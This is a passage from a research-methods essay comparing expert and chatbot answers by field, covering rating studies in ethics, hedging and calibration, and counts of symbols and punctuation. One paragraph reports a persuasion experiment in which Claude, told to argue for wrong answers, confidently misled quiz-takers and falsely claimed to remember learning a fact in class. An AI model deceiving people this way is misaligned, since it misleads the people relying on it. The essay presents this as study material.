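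| The war was avoidable until Russia mobilised | Ask historians how well the answer supports this |

One specialist can check the first three points, and whether they are correct doesn't depend on the reader's view of the war. The last point is an argument, but a historian who disagrees with it can still judge whether the answer addresses the strongest evidence against it and whether the conclusion follows.

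An answer can also mislead without saying anything false. An answer about the causes of the First World War, for example, might describe Germany's promise of support to Austria-Hungary in detail but never mention Russia's mobilisation. Checking each claim would reveal no errors, so the specialist should also list any important evidence and rival interpretations that the answer omits, except those that a short answer could reasonably leave out.

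Raters tend to favour answers that agree with their own views. To test for this in history, a researcher can recruit historians with different views, ask each for their view of the question before they see any answers, and check whether they mark down conclusions they reject. If historians on both sides prefer the same answer, it probably has the better argument, but if they split according to their own views, the win rate mainly reflects which historians took part.

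The same distinction applies in philosophy. A specialist can use Immanuel Kant's writings to check an answer about whether he thought lying was always wrong, but whether he was right is a matter for argument.

### Philosophy and ethics

There is very little evidence from the humanities, and the best-known experiment in philosophy didn't measure the quality of the answers. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), researchers trained GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, further on the works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and the model, and asked people to pick out Dennett's answers. Twenty-five experts on his work were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Lay participants did little better than guessing.

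The experts' mistakes show that the model could imitate Dennett well enough to fool specialists about half the time, but not that its arguments were as good as his, because nobody had to choose the better answer. An expert might have recognised Dennett from a favourite phrase, or picked the model's answer because it sounded more like his books than his own answer did. The model was also specialised to imitate him, so the result provides little evidence about ordinary chatbots, especially current ones.

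*From Text to Discovery* (2026), a survey of language models in research, still relies on this experiment in its section on philosophy as evidence that models can write texts comparable to those of professional philosophers. This is true of the texts' style, but their quality is untested.

More researchers have studied ethical advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, by Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people judged advice on 50 dilemmas and saw no significant difference in nuance.

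These raters weren't experts. Scientific American reports that the researchers recruited them online, and quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advising caution about such studies. Ethical dilemmas have no authoritative answers to check against, so a high rating for "correct" advice may mean only that the raters agreed with it. Some of the columns may also have been in GPT-4o's training data.

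In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) addressed both problems. They tested the older GPT-4 on 20 of Appiah's columns that appeared after its release, and gave it one of his replies as a guide to style. The raters included business students, members of the public, and 17 academics and clergy. Some rated one piece of advice at a time, and others chose the more useful of two, without knowing who had written them.

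The 11 academics and clergy who made direct choices picked GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is about 34% to 75%, so the result is compatible with a clear preference for either side. Business students chose GPT-4's advice 51.3% of the time and the public 59.6%. When participants rated the advice separately, the average scores for usefulness didn't differ significantly.

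Meincke and colleagues then tested 642 members of the public. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% said they would prefer a human expert's to ChatGPT's. Another group read both sets of advice with the sources shown, and 53.2% chose Appiah's. In a third group, which didn't know the sources, 46.3% chose his. Knowing the sources therefore lowered GPT-4's share by about seven percentage points, roughly twice the effect that Parshakov and colleagues found for answers to popular questions.

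Even with perfect raters, these studies would compare a chatbot with only one philosopher, Appiah, and other philosophers might do better or worse. Appiah writes for newspaper readers, who may value a brisk, entertaining reply, and he didn't write his columns to win a comparison.

Other research on moral advice uses weaker baselines, such as professional advice columnists, who are not necessarily experts in ethics. *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) took 50 questions from ten advice columns and asked 404 survey participants to compare the columnists' replies with ChatGPT's. Participants found ChatGPT's more balanced, complete and empathetic.

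In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults rated GPT-4's explanations of why actions were right or wrong higher than human ones. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply, points out that undergraduates wrote the human explanations and argues that style drove the preference. Neither the writers nor the raters were experts, so the study can't show how GPT-4's explanations compare with a moral philosopher's.

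None of these studies asked historians to write or judge an answer. If law counts as one of the humanities, the contract law study is the strongest evidence there. Otherwise, the most direct evidence from qualified raters comes from 11 academics and clergy who chose between answers from an old model and from one newspaper columnist.

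## Hedging and confidence by field

A hedge weakens a writer's commitment to a claim, as in "the letter is probably a forgery," and a booster strengthens it, as in "the letter is clearly a forgery." Researchers who have counted these words in human and chatbot writing disagree about which hedges more, partly because they count in different ways. Counting the words also can't show whether the writer's confidence was justified.

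### Counting hedges and boosters

Suppose an expert's answer has two hedges in 90 words and a chatbot's has four in 250. The chatbot's answer has more hedges but a lower rate, 16 per 1,000 words (4/250 × 1,000) against 22 for the expert (2/90 × 1,000). Rates for single answers are unstable, since one more hedge would raise the expert's to 33. Dividing the total hedges in all of a source's answers by the total words gives a more stable rate.

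The easiest method is to have software search for a list of words. This is fast and repeatable, but it counts some words that aren't hedges. In "You may take the tablets with food", "may" gives permission, and software that ignores capital letters will also count the month of May. In the lists that Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra (2025) used for *Do Formal Stance Strategies Reveal Disciplinary Variation in Professional Scientific Writing?*, "doubt" is a hedge and "no doubt" is a booster, so a program that doesn't check for the longer phrase first would count "no doubt" as both. Software also misses hedges that contain no listed word, such as "the evidence for this is thin".

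Human coders can remove the false matches. For *“We find that…” changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, Yang and Guo (2025) searched 240 research articles for more than 200 expressions and checked every match in context. For example, they kept "could" where it expressed a possibility, but not where it described what a computer model was unable to predict. The two coders worked independently and agreed 95% of the time. Checking by hand takes much longer than an automatic count, and it still misses hedges that aren't on the list, because the coders only checked what the software had found.

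A language model can recognise hedges that aren't on any word list. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, process whole articles. It reported whether each article used hedges and boosters when discussing its results, and rated the strength of the article's claims from 1 to 10. The yes-or-no questions don't distinguish an article with one hedge from an article with a hundred. Thelwall also acknowledges that the model may have based its ratings partly on topic, so a page of equations could be rated as confident whatever its wording. Thelwall didn't compare the ratings with human ratings because the aim was to learn how language models assess confidence.

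### How much researchers hedge in each discipline

Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra counted hedges in about 1.6 million words of research articles from leading journals. The articles date from 2016 to 2020, so ChatGPT can't have influenced them.

| Discipline | Hedges per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Political science | 10.7 |
| Business studies | 10.6 |
| Physics | 9.8 |
| Linguistics | 9.5 |
| Mathematics | 9.2 |
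| Engineering | 8.3 |
| History | 7.1 |
| Chemistry | 6.2 |

In Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra's table, hedges average 8.4 in the four scientific and technical disciplines and 9.5 in the other four, although they write that hedges were more common in the sciences. The averages fit an often-cited 2005 comparison of eight disciplines, in which the linguist Ken Hyland found noticeably more hedges in the humanities and social sciences. But the gap between the two averages is small compared with the differences within each group. For example, physicists hedged more than linguists, and historians hedged less than everyone except chemists.

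The figure for history is low because historians used "can", "could", "may" and "might" less than half as often as physicists did. Those four verbs are all on the hedge list and are much more common than adverbs such as "probably" and "perhaps", which historians used almost three times as often as physicists. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that historians are unusually sure of themselves. The rate for mathematics may be inflated because the list includes "suppose" and "can", which mathematicians use in sentences that express no doubt, such as "suppose that *n* is odd" and "we can now compute the sum". Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra removed false matches by hand, but some may remain.

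Disciplinary norms also change over time. Yang and Guo compared articles from 1960, 1990 and 2020 and found that the rate of hedging had fallen by roughly 37% to 40% in all four disciplines they studied. In mechanical engineering and physics, most of the fall came before 1990, while in education and history the steepest fall came afterwards. Boosters became significantly rarer only in education and history. Since 1990, mechanical engineers and physicists have used more boosters than hedges, although Yang and Guo count "show" and "find" as boosters, even in routine phrases like "the results show".

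Thelwall's results follow the same broad pattern. In a sample of up to 5,000 articles from each of eight journals, GPT-OSS rated claims weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences. Nearly all articles in most of the journals contained hedges, but fewer did in the mathematics and electronics journals, where boosters were more common. Thelwall suggests that a proof may need no hedges, while human behaviour is too varied for much certainty. The order of individual disciplines is uncertain because each is represented by only one journal, and all eight journals belong to one publisher.

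These figures are useful background for a side-by-side comparison, but answers don't need to match them. A physicist explaining ice to a school pupil has no reason to hedge as often as in a journal article.

Recent articles may not show how people write without AI. In *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine learning papers, hedges in abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after chatbots became common, while the rate of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" hardly changed. We would expect this if chatbots were removing cautious words from researchers' drafts. But Yang and Guo found that hedging in other disciplines was declining long before chatbots, so AI may not be the only cause.

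### Do chatbots hedge more than people?

Chatbots appear to hedge more than qualified writers. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) compared licensed therapists' answers to 845 questions on a public advice forum with answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which were given no special instructions. All three chatbots used significantly more hedge words than the therapists.

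The table shows the published effect sizes converted to percentages. Each percentage is the chance that a randomly chosen chatbot answer scores higher than a randomly chosen therapist answer, with a tie counted as half.

| | More hedge words | More words |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90% | 98% |
| Gemini | 77% | 83% |
| Llama | 64% | 98% |

These are raw counts, so longer answers had more room for hedges. Llama's answers were almost always longer than the therapists', but they contained more hedges only 64% of the time, so Llama may well have used fewer hedges per 1,000 words.

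Liu, Salvi and colleagues found the reverse in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), where human persuaders used hedges roughly 40% more often than chatbots. Participants took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, who tried to talk them into a particular answer. The persuader was either another participant, who could earn a bonus for success, or a chatbot (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first experiment and DeepSeek v3 in the second). The human persuaders were members of the public recruited online, so the result doesn't show how experts hedge.

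Student essays show a similar pattern. In *Rhetorical distinctions*, Jiang and Hyland (2025) compared argumentative essays by ChatGPT and British university students, and found that ChatGPT used hedges, boosters and attitude words less often. Their later paper, *Taking a stance* (2026), reports that ChatGPT also used a narrower range of these expressions. Because ChatGPT used fewer boosters as well as fewer hedges, its essays sounded impersonal rather than more emphatic.

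The students are also an uncertain stand-in for experts. Some studies that Yang and Guo review found that students mark doubt and certainty more often than professional writers do, while others found that students hedge less. So a chatbot that hedges less than students could be closer to expert practice or further from it.

*Register alignment of ChatGPT-generated academic texts* (2026) comes closest to testing whether the gap between people and chatbots depends on the field. It compares 200 biology and history texts from journal articles and textbooks, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. ChatGPT imitated journal articles moderately well but textbooks less well, and its biology textbook passages often read like dense research papers. One of the study's three measures, "author-centered stance", combines several grammatical features that express a writer's point of view. Because this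 measure covers more than hedges, the study can't show whether ChatGPT hedges too little in history or too much in biology. It does show that the kind of text matters as well as the discipline, so a researcher who compared human textbooks in one field with human journal articles in another would confuse the two effects.

### Why the results conflict

Length can explain the apparent contradiction between the therapy and persuasion studies. The average human persuader wrote 14 words per chat, and Claude wrote 70. If people used 40% more hedges per word, Claude would still have used about 3.6 times as many per chat (70/(14 × 1.4)). Wang and colleagues counted hedges per answer. If Liu and colleagues had similarly counted them per chat, they would have concluded that the chatbot hedged more. Both studies may therefore be consistent with chatbots using more hedges in total but fewer per 1,000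 words. Confirming this would require dividing the hedge counts in the therapy study by the number of words.

The tasks also differed. A person answering a stranger's question about depression should be careful, while a person trying to win a bonus by changing someone's mind has a reason to sound certain. But this can't by itself explain why people and chatbots differed within the same study.

The prompt may partly explain the chatbots' lower rate of hedging in the persuasion experiment. Liu and colleagues told them to be brief and casual and never to give disclaimers or apologise for their behaviour. The chatbots in the therapy study had no such instructions. Neither study tested the same questions with different prompts, which would be a simple way to measure the effect.

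How much a chatbot hedges depends on the model. The three chatbots in the therapy study answered the same questions under the same conditions, but ChatGPT exceeded the therapists in hedge words by much more than Llama did, even though both models almost always wrote longer answers than the therapists. A claim about how chatbots hedge may therefore be true of only one model. All the models in the therapy and persuasion studies date from 2024, and newer ones may hedge differently.

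The choice of word list also affects the results. *SciZoom* searched for only ten hedges, which is one reason its rates are so much lower than those of Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra. Wang and colleagues give "possibly" and "it depends" as examples but no full list. The therapists wrote "I" and "my" more often than the chatbots, so a list without phrases such as "in my experience" could miss some of their caution.

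The persuasion study has the opposite problem with confident language. Its authors doubt their list of boosters because it includes common words with many other uses, such as "so", "right" and "well". "Largely" is on both the booster list and the hedge list. They have more trust in a separate list of eight "maximizers", extreme words like "absolutely" and "totally", which the chatbots used much more than people did. But neither the maximizer list nor the booster list includes "definitely", which Claude used repeatedly in the published examples, as in "definitely New Zealand", so the counts probably understate how certain the chatbots sounded.

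| | Human writers | Measure | Who hedged more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Licensed therapists | Hedges per answer | Chatbots |
| Liu and colleagues | Paid members of the public | Hedges per 100 words | People |
| Jiang and Hyland | University students | Frequency in essays | People |

The evidence suggests that chatbots hedge at a lower rate than people, but the two studies that support this didn't include experts. The study that included experts can't show whether they or the chatbots hedged at a higher rate.

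### Are the hedges in the right places?

A writer can use the normal number of hedges for a field and still put them on the wrong statements. In the ice example, the chatbot's mistake about 0 °C had no hedge, while the physicist hedged only a correct figure, "roughly 9%". (In that case, "roughly" described the precision of the number and not any doubt about it, so researchers may want to count such words separately.)

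Calibration is the match between how confident a writer is and how often the writer is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain. Words like "probably" have no fixed percentage, so a test of verbal confidence has to be looser. Boosted claims should be right most often, plain statements less often, and hedged claims least often. Asking a chatbot for a percentage afterwards tests something different, because the reader of the original answer sees only its wording.

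Thelwall's second test is indirect evidence that even researchers' wording doesn't depend only on the evidence. GPT-OSS rated how confidently each article stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the eight journals, the discussion was the least confident. The evidence for a result is the same throughout an article, so something else must affect how confidently researchers describe it, or at least how confident they seem to a language model. Thelwall warns that a chatbot with access only to abstracts may repeat their stronger claims, but didn't test any chatbot's answers for this.

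The persuasion experiment shows that a chatbot instructed to mislead can sound confident while giving false answers. For about half the questions, the persuader had to argue for the wrong answer. Claude told one participant that Charles Darwin's ship was HMS Endeavour (it was HMS Beagle) and claimed to remember studying this in class. People answered 70.2% of questions correctly on their own, but only 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and 62.4% when a human did.

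Claude was lying on request, so this doesn't show that it is poorly calibrated when it tries to be accurate. Liu and colleagues also analysed the wording of true and false advice together, so their results can't show whether false advice contained fewer hedges. Maximizers were associated with persuasion in both experiments, but the rate of hedging was not.

Good calibration may even lower an answer's score. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had three language models review 504 papers in versions that differed in how confident they sounded. All three gave lower scores when hedges were added to a confident version, but also when boosters were added to a cautious one, so they weren't simply rewarding confidence. If an LLM judge treats answers the same way, an expert who correctly admits doubt could lose to a chatbot that doesn't. Human raters may react differently. In the contract law study, how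 confident an answer sounded made no significant difference to the professors' choices.

### Tabulating hedges against errors

To test calibration, a researcher can record whether each claim is hedged during the claim-by-claim accuracy check. The specialist should see the claims with the hedges removed, because "the drug may cause liver damage" is much harder to prove false than "the drug causes liver damage", and because the specialist may be more lenient towards cautious wording. The researcher should separately count advice to see a doctor and general warnings that the answer may contain mistakes, since these aren't attached to any particular claim.

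Suppose that the results for two fields are as follows:

| Field and source | Hedged claims | False | Unhedged claims | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences, experts | 40 | 8 (20%) | 260 | 8 (3%) |
| Physical sciences, chatbot | 60 | 6 (10%) | 540 | 27 (5%) |
| Humanities, experts | 120 | 24 (20%) | 180 | 9 (5%) |
| Humanities, chatbot | 90 | 9 (10%) | 510 | 51 (10%) |

In the humanities, the chatbot was slightly more accurate than the experts, with 60 false claims out of 600 (10%) compared with their 33 out of 300 (11%). But the experts hedged 24 of their 33 false claims (73%), while the chatbot hedged only nine of its 60 (15%). A reader who checked only the hedged claims would therefore catch most of the experts' errors but few of the chatbot's. The chatbot's hedges also don't help identify its errors, because its hedged and unhedged claims were equally likely to be false.

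The experts hedged 40% of their claims in the humanities and 13% in the physical sciences. Their hedged claims were false equally often in both fields, so the higher rate in the humanities doesn't mean that the historians were less sure of their facts than they should have been.

Estimating the percentages accurately requires large samples. If eight out of 40 claims are false, the estimate is 20%, with a margin of error of at least ±12 percentage points. Testing whether the hedges work better in some fields than in others requires a separate interaction test.

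Disputed interpretations don't belong in this table, but an answer that states one as fact may still be overconfident. The researcher can ask several specialists in advance which matters are settled, then report how often each source acknowledges a dispute. A source can do this without using a word from a typical hedge list, as in "Historians disagree about this," which is more informative than "perhaps."

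No published study seems to have compared hedges with errors in expert and chatbot answers to the same questions, even within one field. Wang and colleagues counted hedges in qualified therapists' answers but didn't check the answers for accuracy. In the comparison of physicians and ChatGPT on medication questions, specialists checked the answers for errors, but nobody counted hedges. That study's 70 questions would be a practical place to start, because a researcher with the answers and error records would only have to mark which false statements were hedged.

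## Symbols, notation and punctuation by field

A count of symbols depends on which ones the researcher includes and on whether the software reads the chatbot's raw output or the text displayed on screen. Symbols still seem easier to count than hedges, because software can find every comma or equals sign without interpreting the sentence around it. Most published counts come from scientific papers and general prose rather than from expert and chatbot answers to the same questions.

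### Four classes of symbol

A single rate for all "symbols" mixes things that have different causes. A physicist writes an equation because the question calls for one, while a chatbot may add bullet points to an answer on any subject. It is more informative to count four classes separately:

| Class | Examples | What counts as one |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical notation | ½mv², *x* ≤ 5 | An equation or expression |
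| Units and chemical formulas | km/h, µg, H₂O | A unit or formula |
| Punctuation | Commas, dashes, brackets | A mark, or a pair of brackets |
| Layout marks | Bullets, asterisks for bold text | A list item, heading or bold phrase |

The same character can belong to several classes. An asterisk can multiply two numbers, start a bullet point or make a word bold, and brackets can hold an aside, a citation or the *x* in *f*(*x*). Researchers should therefore classify symbols by use. It is easiest to mark whole equations and formulas first, then units and layout marks, and treat the rest as punctuation.

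A researcher could adapt the list in *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (Czuma, 2026), which sorts 51 characters into six classes. The list puts the minus sign with the dashes, under punctuation, but in a study of physics answers it belongs with mathematical notation.

### Raw and displayed text

Chatbots often write equations in LaTeX, a typesetting language that scientists use, and mark headings, lists and bold text in Markdown, a code made of ordinary keyboard characters. A chatbot's website displays both as formatted text, but a researcher who collects answers through an API gets the raw text.

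In LaTeX, the formula for kinetic energy is `$\frac{1}{2}mv^2$`, which has 17 characters, including eight that are neither letters nor digits. The displayed form, ½mv², has four characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a code, classes ½ and ² as numbers, so a program may find no symbols in the displayed form.

Suppose an expert and a chatbot write the same sentence, and the chatbot's raw version is `**Kinetic energy** (in joules) is $\frac{1}{2}mv^2$.` The raw version has 15 characters other than letters, digits and spaces. The displayed sentence has three, which are the two brackets and the full stop. Comparing the chatbot's raw text with the expert's displayed text would make the chatbot seem to use five times as many symbols.

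Online databases can also change human text before a researcher collects it. Czuma checked whether four databases preserved the characters in the abstracts of 4,000 biomedical papers from 2024. PubMed kept typographic punctuation, such as long dashes and curly quotation marks, in only 0.6% of the abstracts that contained it, and substituted plain keyboard characters in the rest. OpenAlex kept it in 34.0%, and the other two databases in at least 96%. All four kept mathematical symbols and Greek letters in more than 95% of abstracts. A study that took its human text from PubMed and its chatbot text from an API would therefore find long dashes almost only in the chatbot text.

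### Converting and counting

The researcher first saves an untouched copy of every answer, then converts both the expert's and the chatbot's answers to displayed text with the same program and checks a sample by eye. Some standard conversions change the meaning, for example by turning 10² into 102.

Writers can also express one formula in several ways, such as ½mv², mv²/2 or 0.5mv². The scoring method in *CMPhysBench* (2025), a physics test for language models, converts fractions, exponents, vectors and derivatives to a standard form before comparing answers. Similar rules would also help a program recognise an equation however the writer typed it.

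Dashes need their own counting rule because the hyphen, minus sign, en dash (–) and em dash (—) are different characters that look alike. Most keyboards have no em dash key, so people often type one or two hyphens instead, while a chatbot can generate the em dash directly. A researcher measuring how often experts and chatbots interrupt sentences should count em dashes and their substitutes, but one using the em dash as a clue to the source should count only the em dash itself.

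The symbol rate is the number of symbols in a class per 1,000 words. The word count should exclude equations, since a program might otherwise count "mv" as a word. A rate is fairer than the share of answers that contain a symbol, because that share rises with answer length. If two writers both use three em dashes per 1,000 words, scattered at random, about 24% of 90-word answers and 53% of 250-word answers will contain one.

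### Why a pooled average misleads

Physics answers contain equations whoever writes them, and history answers rarely do. An average over both fields therefore depends on how much of the text is about physics. This is a problem even when experts and chatbots answer the same questions, because their answers may differ in length by more in one field than in another. Suppose that a researcher counts mathematical expressions and finds the following:

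| | Experts' words | Experts' rate | Chatbot's words | Chatbot's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 10,000 | 40 | 10,000 | 48 |
| History | 10,000 | 2 | 20,000 | 3 |
| Both fields pooled | 20,000 | 21 | 30,000 | 18 |

The chatbot uses more notation than the experts in both fields, but its pooled rate is lower because two thirds of its words are about history. Pooling can also create a difference where none exists. If the chatbot had used notation at the same rate as the experts in each field, but had written twice as much as they did in physics and the same amount in history, its pooled rate would have been 27, compared with 21 for the experts.

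The solution is to average the rates for each field with equal weights, which gives 21 for the experts and 25.5 for the chatbot in the table. The same applies to types of question within a field, because working out how far a car will skid takes several equations, while arguing about whether to pay for a particle collider may take none.

### Punctuation in scientific papers

The best recent counts of punctuation come from papers that chatbots revised or may have revised. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo improve 3,000 passages from papers on language technology, using prompts like those researchers use on their own drafts. The revised passages contained fewer brackets, more commas and possibly more dashes than the human originals.

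The difference in brackets may be due more to deleted references than to punctuation habits. Miletić and Falk note that the model often removed references, and papers in this field usually cite sources in brackets, as in "(Smith, 2020)". Deleting such a reference also removes a comma, so the deletions can't explain why the revised texts had more commas.

Em dashes have become much more common in medical papers. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, examined the discussion sections of 69,632 preprints (papers posted before peer review). The share with at least one em dash rose from 4.2% before ChatGPT's release to 11.6% afterwards. Most of the rise came between 2023 and 2025, when the share went from 4.4% to 20.3%. Em dash use hardly changed in acknowledgements, which authors have less reason to polish. The timing fits the spread of chatbots but doesn't prove that they caused the rise.

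An em dash is also a poor test of whether AI helped write a particular text. Among 2025 preprints whose authors declared AI help with the writing, only 32.1% had an em dash in the discussion section, compared with 19.9% of the others.

In *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) counted three punctuation marks per 1,000 words in preprint abstracts from four fields. They then tested whether the trend changed after November 2022. The table shows the change in the yearly trend, measured in standard deviations of the monthly rates before that date.

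| Field | Em dashes | Colons | Semicolons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | +2.35 | +2.32 | +1.62 |
| Quantitative biology | +1.45 | +1.15 | +0.41 |
| Statistics | +1.46 | +1.08 | +0.45 |
| Medicine | +2.84 | +0.08 | +0.09 |

The trend for em dashes turned upwards in all four fields. The trend for colons changed clearly in every field except medicine, and the trend for semicolons changed clearly only in AI. These figures measure changes in trend, not how common each mark is, so they don't show that medical abstracts have the most em dashes. Hubarava and Ineichen analysed each field separately because the AI papers, 63% of the total, would have dominated a pooled result. They found that the trend for em dashes in titles moved in the opposite direction from the trend in abstracts, which is another reason to compare only texts of the same type.

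### Differences between models and kinds of text

How often a chatbot uses em dashes depends on the model and the prompt. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked 12 models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. Without further instructions, their rates ranged from zero for two Llama models to 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words for GPT-4.1. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23, with a range of 0.33 to 17.12. These included literary criticism, journalism and technical writing, so the comparison with the models' essays is loose.

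In a second test, Freeburg told four of the models to avoid Markdown, and then to avoid em dashes as well. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No Markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No Markdown or em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An instruction about layout can thus change punctuation without mentioning it. This matters for side-by-side comparisons because researchers often tell chatbots to write plain prose. For example, the contract law researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro not to use bullet points. In Freeburg's first test, a similar but broader instruction cut that model's em dashes from 3.53 per 1,000 words to zero, although the test used only three essays per condition. Punctuation counts from the contract law answers might therefore be weak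 evidence of how Gemini writes by default.

Freeburg proposes that models learn from Markdown to use dashes as dividers, and that later training strengthens or weakens the habit. The theory is hard to test, as Freeburg acknowledges, because it fits both models that use many em dashes and models that use none.

Models also differ in their Markdown formatting. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) counts six kinds of formatting, including headings, bullets and bold text, and finds a distinctive pattern for each model. ChatGPT tended to add headings and bold the key point of each list item, while Claude mostly used simple lists.

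How well punctuation identifies AI writing also depends on the kind of text. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, trained a simple program to tell human from AI text using 14 features of style. Punctuation was among the five most useful features for Wikipedia articles and scientific abstracts, but not for Reddit answers, how-to guides or stories. It was in the top five for five of the eight models tested, and variety of vocabulary was a far more consistent clue.

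That study measured punctuation as the share of characters that are among 32 keyboard marks, which include the dollar signs, backslashes and asterisks of LaTeX and Markdown but not the em dash. The result for scientific abstracts may therefore partly reflect raw notation. Shan and colleagues also found that AI editing leaves different traces from AI writing, so the extra commas in revised papers may not appear in answers that a chatbot writes from scratch.

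### The missing counts

The closest evidence from paired answers is the HC3 corpus of early 2023, in which Guo and colleagues found that punctuation made up a smaller share of ChatGPT's English answers than of the human ones. They pooled the sources, so the human figure mainly reflects Reddit users. Volunteers also noticed that people used brackets to explain things, but nobody counted them. *Differentiate ChatGPT-generated and Human-written Medical Texts* (2023) reports that human medical texts contained more numbers than ChatGPT's, but it didn't compare experts' answers with a chatbot's.

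A limited search found no study that counts equations, units or chemical formulas in expert and chatbot answers to the same questions, field by field. The OpenScholar answers would be a practical starting point because they cover physics, computer science and biomedicine. But the chatbots date from 2024, and new answers would be needed for chemistry and the humanities.

A fuller study could use the grid of 120 questions described earlier, with an expert answer and a chatbot answer to each. The experts would need software that makes equations and subscripts easy to enter. In a plain text box, a physicist might write "half the mass times the speed squared", and the symbol count would then reflect the text box rather than the physicist's usual notation. The chatbot should answer each question twice, once with no instructions about style and once with the prompt the researcher plans to use. Two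 people who don't know who wrote each answer should check how the program classified a sample of the symbols. The researcher can then use the same interaction test as for ratings to check whether the gap between experts and chatbot differs by field.

Specialists should also check that the notation is correct, because a symbol rate doesn't measure accuracy. An answer that gives a dose in mg instead of µg has the same symbol rate as the correct answer, but the dose is 1,000 times too high.
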